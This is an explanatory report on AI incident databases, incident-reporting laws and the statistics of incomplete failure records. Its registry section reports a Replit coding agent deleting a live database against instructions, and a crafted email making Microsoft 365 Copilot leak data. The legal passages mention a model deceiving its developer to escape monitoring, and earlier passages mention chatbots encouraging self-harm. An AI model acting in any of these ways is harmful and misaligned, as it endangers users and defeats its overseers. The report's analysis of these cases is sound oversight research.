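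One entry can also represent thousands of harms. Mengesha and colleagues found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 on chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The 2024 entries each concerned one person's suicide. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three summaries of many cases, one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Together, the twelve entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

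The number of entries rose sixfold in a year, and the number of harms they described rose at least 5,000-fold. Both rose much faster than Mengesha and colleagues' separate estimate of all such failures, which rose by a factor of 1.7.

Editorial decisions can change the totals too. Atherton and McGregor let editors create one incident for a coordinated campaign and another for a single event within it, if both are useful to people who search the database. They also tell editors to leave out errors confined to testing. That rule might exclude the three safety tests if someone submitted them today.

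Incident counts by company need similar care. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. Both companies have huge numbers of users, and Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a sound measure of exposure. They add that merging two names for the same company can change its count without any new incident.

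### A comparison with mandatory collision reports

Companies that test automated vehicles on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. These reports are separate from the federal ones and do not depend on press interest. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, treating the reports as the closest available approximation of the truth. Sean McGregor, who started the database, is a co-author of the paper.

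The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025. The paper counts 85 months, but those dates span 74, so either the dates or the count must be wrong. The percentages below use the paper's count of 85 months.

The database listed between zero and four vehicle incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, so the database count accounts for only about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. Since news coverage takes time, Abraham and colleagues also tried shifting one series by up to six months in either direction. The correlation was highest with the database two months behind, but it was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

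The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on how health agencies describe epidemics. The phases include "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", which means that incidents continue but safety measures have reduced them. The phase depends on how the month's count compares with its usual level and whether it is rising. They classified the two records separately, and the phases matched in 15.3% of months.

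Some agreement would happen by luck. If each record kept its own mix of phases but in random order, the two would be expected to agree in 9.7% of months. A statistic called Cohen's kappa compares the improvement over luck with the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The records agreed in 13 of 85 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

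Much of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no vehicle incident in 46 of the 85 months. The researchers put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", but California had at least one collision every month, so the two records could not match. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months. If chance still accounts for about eight of those matches, kappa for the 39 months is about 0.15, which is better but still poor.

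Abraham and colleagues also used software to find when the typical level of each series changed. They found five shifts in the collision reports and three in the database, and only two of the dates coincided.

The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Its reported collisions, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to nearly zero. Yet vehicle incidents in the database were slightly more common in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attribute to a surge in media coverage. The increase could easily be chance, but someone who looked only at the database's monthly counts could not have told that a major fleet had left the road.

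The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database because the two records cover different kinds of events. The database includes near misses, incidents involving driver assistance systems and incidents outside California, while the state's record includes minor collisions that no newspaper would report.

Small counts also weaken any correlation. If California averaged 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the database recorded an unbiased random sample of 7% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because chance has a large effect on such small counts. The actual correlation of 0.123 is well below that, so small counts are probably not the whole explanation.

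Automated vehicles should be one of the easier subjects for a news-based database to track, since crashes happen on public streets and journalists follow the companies closely. Slow harms are harder to capture. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the example of children gradually becoming dependent on an AI system, which rarely produces a single event to report. There is no mandatory record of such harms to compare with the databases.

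### How long incidents take to appear

For vehicle incidents, Abraham and colleagues give a mean delay of 170 days between the event and the report. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), they give a median of one day for incidents after 2021. A mean and a median are not directly comparable, so these figures do not show that vehicle incidents take 170 times as long to surface.

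The mean is the sum of the delays divided by their number, so a few very long delays can dominate it. The median is the middle delay when they are sorted by length, and it hardly changes if the longest delay gets longer. For example, delays of 1, 2, 17, 30 and 800 days have a median of 17 days but a mean of 170.

The mean delay for the recent deepfake incidents was 17 days. For vehicle incidents, the curve that the paper's researchers fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. Delays for vehicle incidents were about ten times as long as those for deepfake incidents when comparing means, and 17 times as long when comparing medians.

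| | Vehicle incidents, 2014–2025 | Deepfake incidents after 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 170 days | 17 days |
| Median delay | About 17 days (from the fitted curve) | 1 day |

The figures still cover different periods. The vehicle figures include incidents from years before the database existed, while the deepfake figures leave out early incidents that took several years to surface.

Editors' dating rules may explain another part of the gap. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors use the date of the event if they can establish it, and otherwise a substitute, such as the date of the first public report. That substitute makes the recorded delay close to zero even if the harm began months earlier. A crash usually has a known date, but a fake video may circulate for weeks before anyone notices it. The median of one day may therefore partly reflect how often editors had to use the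 substitute.

### Whether experts can read the database better

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical software cannot interpret the database reliably without people who know the industry. To support this, they read the vehicle entries themselves and tried to identify turning points without using the collision reports. They left out the few incidents outside California, and also left out Tesla incidents because a human was supervising the car. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on how far the cars drive.

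Expert reading produced three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016; a Cruise crash with several injuries in June 2022, which marked the company's expansion; and the Cruise pedestrian accident in October 2023, which marked its departure. In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Abraham and colleagues write that such reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

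The next table compares both methods with the five shifts in the collision reports. It leaves out two dates with no counterpart in those reports: the February 2016 incident, which came before the shared period, and an October 2022 shift that the software found in the database.

| Shift in the collision reports | Software's match in the database | Experts' match in the database |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | None | None |
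| February 2021 | February 2021 | None |
| December 2021 | None | June 2022, six months later |
| August 2023 | None | October 2023, two months later |
| November 2024 | November 2024 | None |

The experts also matched two of the five shifts, with less precise dates than the software. Abraham and colleagues consider the experts' two the most important for policy, because the period between them had the highest risk level in the collision reports. This is reasonable, but they do not describe any rule, set in advance, for which shifts mattered or how close a date had to be to count as a match.

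Hindsight is the more serious problem. The researchers already knew that Cruise had expanded and then collapsed, which made it easy to pick the two Cruise entries from a list of 75 incidents. Someone without that knowledge might have chosen others. The exercise shows that readers can find entries that fit a history they already know, but it doesn't show that they could have recognised a turning point at the time.

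The paper's deepfake analysis shows how easily researchers can fit an explanation to a result after the fact. The software found a lasting rise in deepfake risk from March 2022, after adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools. The paper attributes the rise to the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, one of them Roop. But its appendix describes Roop as being behind a viral explosion in 2023, about a year later. Because there is no mandatory record of deepfakes, the data could not be used to correct a mistaken explanation.

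The experts' findings from the vehicle entries were also limited. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was. A regulator that issues the permits would already know about those changes.

In a better test, experts would identify turning points in new entries as they arrive and commit to dates before seeing the collision reports. Researchers could give the same entries to readers who know little about the industry. If the experts did clearly better, their judgement might also be useful in fields that have no mandatory record.

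### What the Agent Incident Registry can support

*The Agent Incident Registry*, by Divyanshu Kumar and colleagues, started with 602 candidate records of failures and weaknesses in AI agents, disclosed up to 5 September 2026. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a link and a supporting word-for-word quotation. One curator decided the labels. A second person checked them all but could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people would agree independently. The authors' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

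The registry's main group consists of 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. In 81 of them (24%), a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. The registry separates these cases from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which the registry counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry counts this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

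The registry doesn't record how many tasks agents attempted, so the 24% is not a failure rate. The share also depends heavily on who publishes. In the full catalogue, researchers and vendors contributed 285 records of weaknesses and demonstrations, of which only five involved real harm. The other 202 records describe attacks and accidents in actual use, and 179 of those involved harm. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share in the main group would fall from 24% to 19% even if no agent became safer. Removing the records from the largest source, a security research site, raises the share from 24% to 31%.

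The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Real harm appears in 54% of the main records on fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those on assistants. Autonomy may make agents more dangerous, but the two groups also contain different kinds of records. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 are weaknesses or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents, so most of the assistant records had little chance of involving real harm, whatever the effect of autonomy.

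The records are much better suited to finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent retrieves. InjecAgent therefore doesn't test for failures that happen without an attacker, such as an agent deleting a customer's database by mistake. The full catalogue has 92 failures of this kind, and 87 of them caused real harm, for example when an agent ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked it to publish.

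A tester could use these records to design tests with ordinary tasks and no attacker. One test might give an agent more permissions than it needs, and another might interrupt it halfway through a job to check whether it recovers safely. The records are less useful for choosing safeguards, because 390 of the 487 have no information on whether a safeguard worked.

The number of records of each type is also a poor guide to how many tests that type deserves. A campaign gets one record however many victims it has, and one record covers an experiment that led to more than 30,000 real downloads. To set priorities, testers would have to learn from the companies that run the agents how often they face each situation and how much damage a failure would do.

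## Why organisations report failures or keep silent

Incident databases omit some failures because the organisations responsible decided not to announce them, and others because those organisations don't know about them. Laws that require reports, protection for people who file them and the risk of exposure can change how many failures become public. An overseer therefore needs to know what an organisation gains and loses by reporting in order to interpret a count of reported failures.

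### The cost of disclosure and the cost of silence

Consider an organisation that has found a failure nobody else knows about and wants only to keep its costs down. Disclosing the failure costs D, which includes lost customers and legal claims. Silence costs nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability p. Exposure then costs C, which is higher than D because the organisation also has to explain why it hid the failure. On average, silence costs p × C, so the organisation discloses if

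D < p × C, or equivalently p > D / C

If disclosing a failure costs an organisation 1 million and being exposed costs it 10 million, it discloses only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. At 5%, silence costs 500,000 on average, half as much as disclosure, so the organisation keeps quiet. To change that decision, an overseer would have to raise the chance of exposure above 10%, raise the cost of exposure above 20 million, or cut the cost of disclosure below 500,000.

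The chance that a failure will be exposed varies greatly between the fields covered so far. A lawyer who cites an invented case is fairly likely to be caught, because the other side gains by checking. The chance is probably much lower for a chatbot company whose model gives slightly worse answers in private conversations.

### What this model leaves out

Many organisations report failures when the law requires it, without weighing whether they would be caught if they kept silent. A compliance officer who knows that a report is due will usually file it. But the duty has to be clear, because an organisation that wants to avoid reporting can exploit any doubt about whether an event qualifies.

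Disclosure can also benefit a company, because customers may believe its other safety claims if it describes its faults openly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, argues that companies compete to be safer when they publish safety information that others can verify. This probably works best if all of them publish, since a company that publishes alone may look like the least safe.

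The more staff know about a failure, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. If five people know, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 5%. If 20 know, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, which is enough to make disclosure cheaper than silence in the example above. A company could reduce this risk by telling fewer people, but that would leave fewer people to help fix the fault.

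California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects some of these people. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, shows that the new protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law does not mention journalists. They also need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a substantial danger of catastrophe. These rules would probably not protect an engineer who reported that a chatbot had become slightly less accurate.

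Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Practice varied before that law took full effect. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that four, from Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI, included an explicit channel for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Companies may have channels that their frameworks do not describe.

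The model also assumes that the organisation knows about the failure, but Tesla, for example, may have filed some crash reports late because it had not noticed the crashes. An organisation can also choose to remain ignorant. If disclosing each failure it finds will cost 1 million, it has a reason to spend less on looking for them.

### What the laws on AI incidents require

The EU, California and New York have each passed laws that require some AI companies to report some failures. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants.

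| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
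| What they must report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each member state | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
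| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | A yearly summary without names, from 2028 |

The dates for Article 73 reflect an amendment that came into force in July 2026. It postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Few reports under Article 73 are therefore likely before those dates.

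These laws all leave out most of the failures described in earlier sections. An EU "serious incident" involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that near misses do not count.

The US definition is narrower in most respects. A critical safety incident can be a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. It can also be harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Actual harm is required except when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke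 this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's flattering update, Anthropic's misrouted requests and Apple's false headlines would not qualify.

The computing threshold also excludes many models. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can build a very capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports on such models. The law requires California's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the definition needs updating. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's, for federal rules on testing and transparency.

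When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, although an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as running from the incident itself. The law therefore limits how long a developer may keep a known incident from the authorities, but not how long it may take to notice one. A developer that notices an incident after a year and reports it two weeks later has met the deadline.

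Under the amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. A company could delay a report in California by prolonging its investigation, which would be harder to justify in New York.

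The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. In both states, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, can be fined for failing to report. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Smaller developers that pass the computing threshold have the same duty to report, but neither law sets a fine for those that fail to do so.

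Adding a $1 million fine to the $10 million cost of exposure in the earlier example would lower the threshold for disclosure from 10% to about 9%. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's original bill set a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation. A fine of that size would have lowered the threshold to 5%, but the amendment cut the maximum to $1 million.

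Both states exempt individual reports from their public-records laws. Since few companies train such large models, even the yearly summaries may have to be vague to avoid identifying them. New York's regulator could add reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

### Whether the White House accord adds public reports

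In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump, but it does not appear to add any public reporting of failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out.

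*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments by AI labs. By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The roadmap will describe plans rather than failures, and none of the commitments requires a company to publish an audit or report an incident.

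The auditors' reports will go to the companies' boards, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). This could still affect what becomes public, because a manager who wants to hide a fault from the board will also have to hide it from an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the audits, and outsiders will not be able to check the findings unless a company chooses to publish them.

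### Evidence on what changes reporting

Aviation has the best-known scheme for protecting people who report safety problems. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension if the violation was accidental and the pilot reported it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with recent violations.

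Denmark offers a simple comparison of reporting with and without protection, which the American scheme does not because it has run since 1976. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected them from punishment if they did so promptly, and kept their reports confidential. Gross negligence and failure to report remained punishable. As a result, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004).

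Nearly all of the increase must have come from more reporting, because Danish airspace cannot have become 60 times as dangerous in a year. It is less clear which part of the law caused the increase, since the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality all began together. Many of the new reports may also have described minor events that nobody would have reported before.

A scheme that relies on busy people to send in reports can miss most cases, as research on drug side effects shows. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of side effects missing from official reports. Researchers can measure this by finding cases another way, such as reading patients' medical records, and checking how many had been reported to the authorities. The median share missing was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies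 of specific serious reactions.

When so few failures are reported, a small change in reporting can distort a trend. If the unreported share fell from 94% to 88%, the count would double with no change in the number of failures.

A legal duty to report does not necessarily stop organisations from keeping silent. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published two studies of harm to hospital patients. Both used a sample of older and disabled patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme. Doctors had reviewed the patients' records for signs of harm caused by medical care, and the investigators checked which of those events the hospitals had reported.

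*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that hospitals' internal systems had recorded only 14% of the events that harmed patients. For 62% of all such events, staff had not thought a report was needed. For about 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not this time.

Some states legally require hospitals to report certain harmful events. *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* estimated that 12% of harmful events nationwide met a state's criteria for mandatory reporting. Hospitals had reported only 1% of all harmful events, and so at most about one in 12 of those the law covered. The inspector general thought the main reason was that staff had not recognised the events as reportable, and that deliberate concealment was less important.

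These findings suggest that larger fines for concealment would have a limited effect on the reporting of AI failures that are hard to recognise. A doctor who does not realise that a scan-reading tool has become less accurate will not report it under any scheme. Bommasani and colleagues similarly write that organisations must be equipped to monitor for whatever they have to report. They also cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

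None of this research compares a mandatory scheme with a voluntary one in otherwise similar conditions. A regulator could make this comparison by requiring failure reports for some types of AI system a year before others. Independent testers could measure failures in both groups to tell whether a difference in reports came from better reporting or more failures.

What worked in aviation may also work less well for AI companies. A pilot who reports a near miss could have died in it, and wants others to avoid the same mistake. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work best for risks that reporters and regulators both want to reduce. A chatbot company may gain from a feature that harms some users, for example because it keeps people talking longer, and immunity would give it little reason to report those harms. The aviation schemes also protect individuals, while the AI laws require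 companies to report.

### Mandatory reports or protected ones

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that a voluntary record mostly covers organisations that choose to be open. If every company has to report the same events, an overseer can at least ask why one of them has filed nothing. A company is also less likely to lose customers by admitting a fault if its competitors have to admit theirs.

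A company can meet a legal duty to report while revealing very little. California law requires only four things on its reporting form: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could answer in a few sentences without explaining the cause. It may add details later but does not have to.

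Sidhu and colleagues propose collecting information in stages, which would make it easier to report before an investigation is complete. A first report would identify the system, how people were using it, the type and rough extent of the harm, and the suspected causes. The reporter would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and could provide a fuller analysis in later reports under the same ID number. Some companies might never send that analysis, so the authority would need the power to demand it.

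Hospital leaders have argued that a duty to report publicly can make people less candid. Weissman and colleagues (2005), in *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, surveyed 203 senior executives of hospitals in six US states. About 69% expected a mandatory scheme without confidentiality to discourage staff from reporting incidents even inside the hospital, and 79% expected it to encourage lawsuits. These answers are weaker evidence than the Danish figures because they are predictions, and the executives' hospitals would pay for the lawsuits.

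Confidentiality makes disclosure less damaging to an organisation because customers and competitors do not see the report, but this also means they cannot act on it. If a developer privately told an authority that its model had deceived its monitors, a hospital using the model would not know to take precautions. Researchers could not check the developer's explanation or whether the authority had acted.

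Bommasani and colleagues write that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harms from technology, so policy should often favour information that the public can see. However, they accept that governments may keep the contents of incident reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information, and suggest that agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers. They recommend a hybrid scheme that requires developers to report incidents and lets users report them voluntarily.

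SB 53 broadly follows that recommendation, since members of the public can report incidents too. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and must review those from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. If users learn that nobody reads their reports, they will probably stop sending them.

Bommasani and colleagues propose letting developers avoid some mandatory reporting if they test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. This would reward testing, but it could make the record worse, because incident reports are most useful for failures that tests miss. An exempt developer might have excellent test results and not report a problem that appeared only in use.

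Researchers disagree about how much companies should have to report. Bommasani and colleagues want to begin with a narrow set of harms and expand it later, because reporting schemes in other fields have sometimes collected so many trivial events that the important ones were hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase at Georgetown University to require reports of all incidents and near misses, however minor. Its supporters argue that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in total.

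The broader scheme would detect gradual failures better, but the authority would have more reports to review. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure will cost the responsible US agency billions of dollars over ten years. A compromise would be to require individual reports only for serious harm, and monthly totals for minor failures and near misses. The totals would cost little to process, and the authority could ask for details if they rose suddenly.

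Authorities could also publish the date, type of system, harm and remedy from each report after a short delay, while keeping the names of staff and the details of unfixed security flaws confidential. An overseer could then count failures and measure delays without exposing the people who reported them. Companies would still face embarrassment, so they would probably be less candid than under complete secrecy.

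### Why punishing high counts can reward silence

Fining companies for each failure they report would give them a financial reason to report fewer failures and to look for them less. Suppose company A's system fails 100 times in a year, and A finds 80 of the failures and reports them all. Company B's system fails 200 times, but B finds only 40 of the failures and reports 20. If a regulator fined companies $50,000 for each reported failure, A would pay $4 million and B $1 million, even though B's system failed twice as often.

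Public rankings would discourage companies from reporting failures if customers avoided the company with the most reports. Publicly traded companies' high share of AI medical device recalls, for example, may partly reflect better reporting.

A regulator can reverse the incentive by penalising concealment more than failure. Suppose it fines a company $50,000 for a failure the company reports, and has a 5% chance of discovering one the company hides. By the model at the start of this section, the fine for knowingly hiding a failure has to exceed $1 million (50,000 / 0.05) before reporting becomes cheaper. The regulator could instead waive the fine for prompt reports, while leaving victims free to sue over the harm. Even a small fine for concealment would then be enough, as long as reporting had no other costs.

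This does not help with failures that a company never looked for, because the company has concealed nothing. The regulator would have to judge the company's monitoring directly. It could have independent testers measure how often a system fails and compare the result with the company's records. If the testers found 200 failures and the company had recorded 40 of them, the regulator could penalise the poor monitoring, even if the company had reported few failures.

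## Estimating failure rates and delays from incomplete records

Many failures never enter the public record, even under strict reporting laws. Epidemiologists, insurers and drug regulators have the same problem and have developed ways to estimate what is missing. Most of these methods need only simple arithmetic, but each depends on an assumption that is often false for records of AI failures.

### Correcting for late reports

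To correct a recent month's count for reports that have not arrived yet, an analyst can divide it by the share that normally arrive by this point:

estimated total = reports so far / share expected to have arrived

The table gives invented figures for an authority's records at the end of April. Of the reports on failures in January and February, 40% arrived in the same month as the failure, 40% one month later and 20% two months later.

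| Month of failure | Reports in the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| February | 24 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| March | 28 | 28 | Not yet known | 56 / 0.80 = 70 (estimate) |
| April | 30 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 30 / 0.40 = 75 (estimate) |

The uncorrected counts are 50, 60, 56 and 30, which looks like a sharp fall. The corrected counts rise every month.

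Insurers use this approach, called the chain ladder method, to estimate claims they have not yet received. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) gives the formula behind it. The expected number of reports about period t that arrive with a delay of d is λₜ × p_d, where λₜ is the expected final total for that period and p_d is the share that arrives with that delay. The shares add up to 1 and are the same for every period.

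The method fails when reports start to arrive faster or slower than before. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) examines publicly reported data breaches. Of the breaches that happened in January 2022, 5 became public that month and 91 by the end of the year. For February, the figures were 10 and 75. An analyst who divided February's first count by January's share (5/91, or 5.5%) would have estimated 182 breaches, more than twice the number recorded by December.

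The error can be much larger. In December 2022, 155 breaches became public in the month they happened. Using January's share to estimate that month's total would give about 2,800 breaches, although the whole six-year dataset contains only 859. Some models, such as the one in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023), let the delays change over time. This helps more with gradual changes than with sudden ones, such as those caused by a new law with a short reporting deadline.

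To measure delays, an analyst needs to know when each event entered the record, which a database may not show. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) uses almost a year of weekly copies of an armed conflict database to find when each event first appeared. Researchers could do the same with AI incident databases.

The correction does not account for failures that nobody ever reports. The 75 in the example is a forecast of the final number of reports, and the number of failures may be far higher.

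### Why delays look shorter than they are

As with retractions and recalls, delays look too short if an analyst measures them only for errors that people have already found. In an invented example, a chatbot makes ten serious errors a month. Users find five of them after one month and five after nine, so the true average delay is five months. By the end of the first year, users have found 55 errors after one month and 15 after nine months, and the average delay for these 70 errors is 2.7 months. Of the 50 errors not yet found, 45 are ones that take nine months to find.

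*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how this bias affected early estimates for COVID-19. Correcting for it raised the estimated average time from infection to symptoms from 3.49 days to 4.69 days, and the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14 days.

The bias is worse when the number of cases is growing, because a larger share of them is recent. Charniga and colleagues cite research in which the average delay was underestimated by up to 50%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report by the security company VulnCheck, found that the median time from the publication of a software flaw to its first known use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Growth may explain part of this fall. The number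 of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months, so the flaws under attack probably included more new ones, which can only have short delays. The number attacked within 31 days of publication was steady at around 200.

Survival analysis reduces the bias by including the cases that are still open. It estimates the share that remains open after a given time:

share still open = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

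For each interval, n is the number of cases still open and under observation at the start, and d is the number closed during it.

Suppose an audit finds 100 papers with invented references, 60 published two years ago and 40 published one year ago (all figures here are hypothetical). Journals correct 10 of the 100 within a year of publication, including 6 of the older papers. In the second year, they correct 9 of the 54 older papers that remain. The estimated share still uncorrected after two years is (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 9/54) = 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.75. The median time to correction among the 19 corrected papers is less than a year, but the median for all the papers must be more than two years, because an estimated three-quarters are still uncorrected at that point.

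This calculation assumes that journals will treat the newer papers as they treated the older ones at the same age. It also needs a list of affected papers that includes the uncorrected ones. The audit by Topaz and colleagues could supply such a list for biomedicine, and Lee and colleagues used the FDA's list of authorised devices in this way for recalls. No similar list exists for unnoticed chatbot faults.

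### Using two lists to estimate the total

Two incomplete lists of the same kind of incident can reveal roughly how many incidents are missing from both. If the lists are independent:

estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B / incidents on both

In an invented example, list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 12 are on both. List A contains 12 of the 40 incidents on list B, or 30%. If list A also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.30 = 200, the same as 60 × 40 / 12. The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither.

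The estimate is too low when both lists draw on the same news. Suppose there are 200 incidents but newspapers cover only 80 of them. List A contains 60 of those 80 and list B contains 40. If the lists are compiled independently from those 80, 30 incidents will be on both, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. This is the number of incidents in the news, so the estimate misses the other 120.

Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. An estimate based on the overlap between the two databases' records would therefore reveal little about failures that journalists never hear about.

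Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the analyst misses four pairs of entries that describe the same incidents, the overlap falls from 12 to 8 and the estimate rises from 200 to 300. The estimate also rises if the lists cover different kinds of incidents, for example those reported in different languages. When the overlap is small, chance can also shift the estimate substantially, since an overlap of 9 would give 267 and an overlap of 15 would give 160.

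Lists compiled using different detection methods are more suitable. Austin's school bus cameras and Waymo's own monitoring, for example, detect violations in different ways. If Waymo shared its records, an analyst could estimate how many violations both had missed. The estimate could still be too low, because some violations might be hard for both to detect.

### Looking for unusual patterns in reports

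Drug regulators often have many reports about a product but do not know how many people use it. They can still look for problems that make up an unusually large share of a product's reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. The usual measure is a ratio:

ratio = (a / n) / (b / m)

Here a is the number of reports of one problem with the product, out of n reports on that product. For the comparison products, b of the m reports describe the same problem.

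In an invented example, 30 of 100 reports on an AI scan reader describe misreadings, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports on other scan readers. Misreadings make up six times as large a share of the AI reader's reports (0.30 / 0.05 = 6). This is a reason to investigate the product, but it does not mean that the product misreads scans six times as often. If hospitals used it for a million scans and the others for 100,000, its rate of reported misreadings was 30 per million scans, compared with 500 per million for the others.

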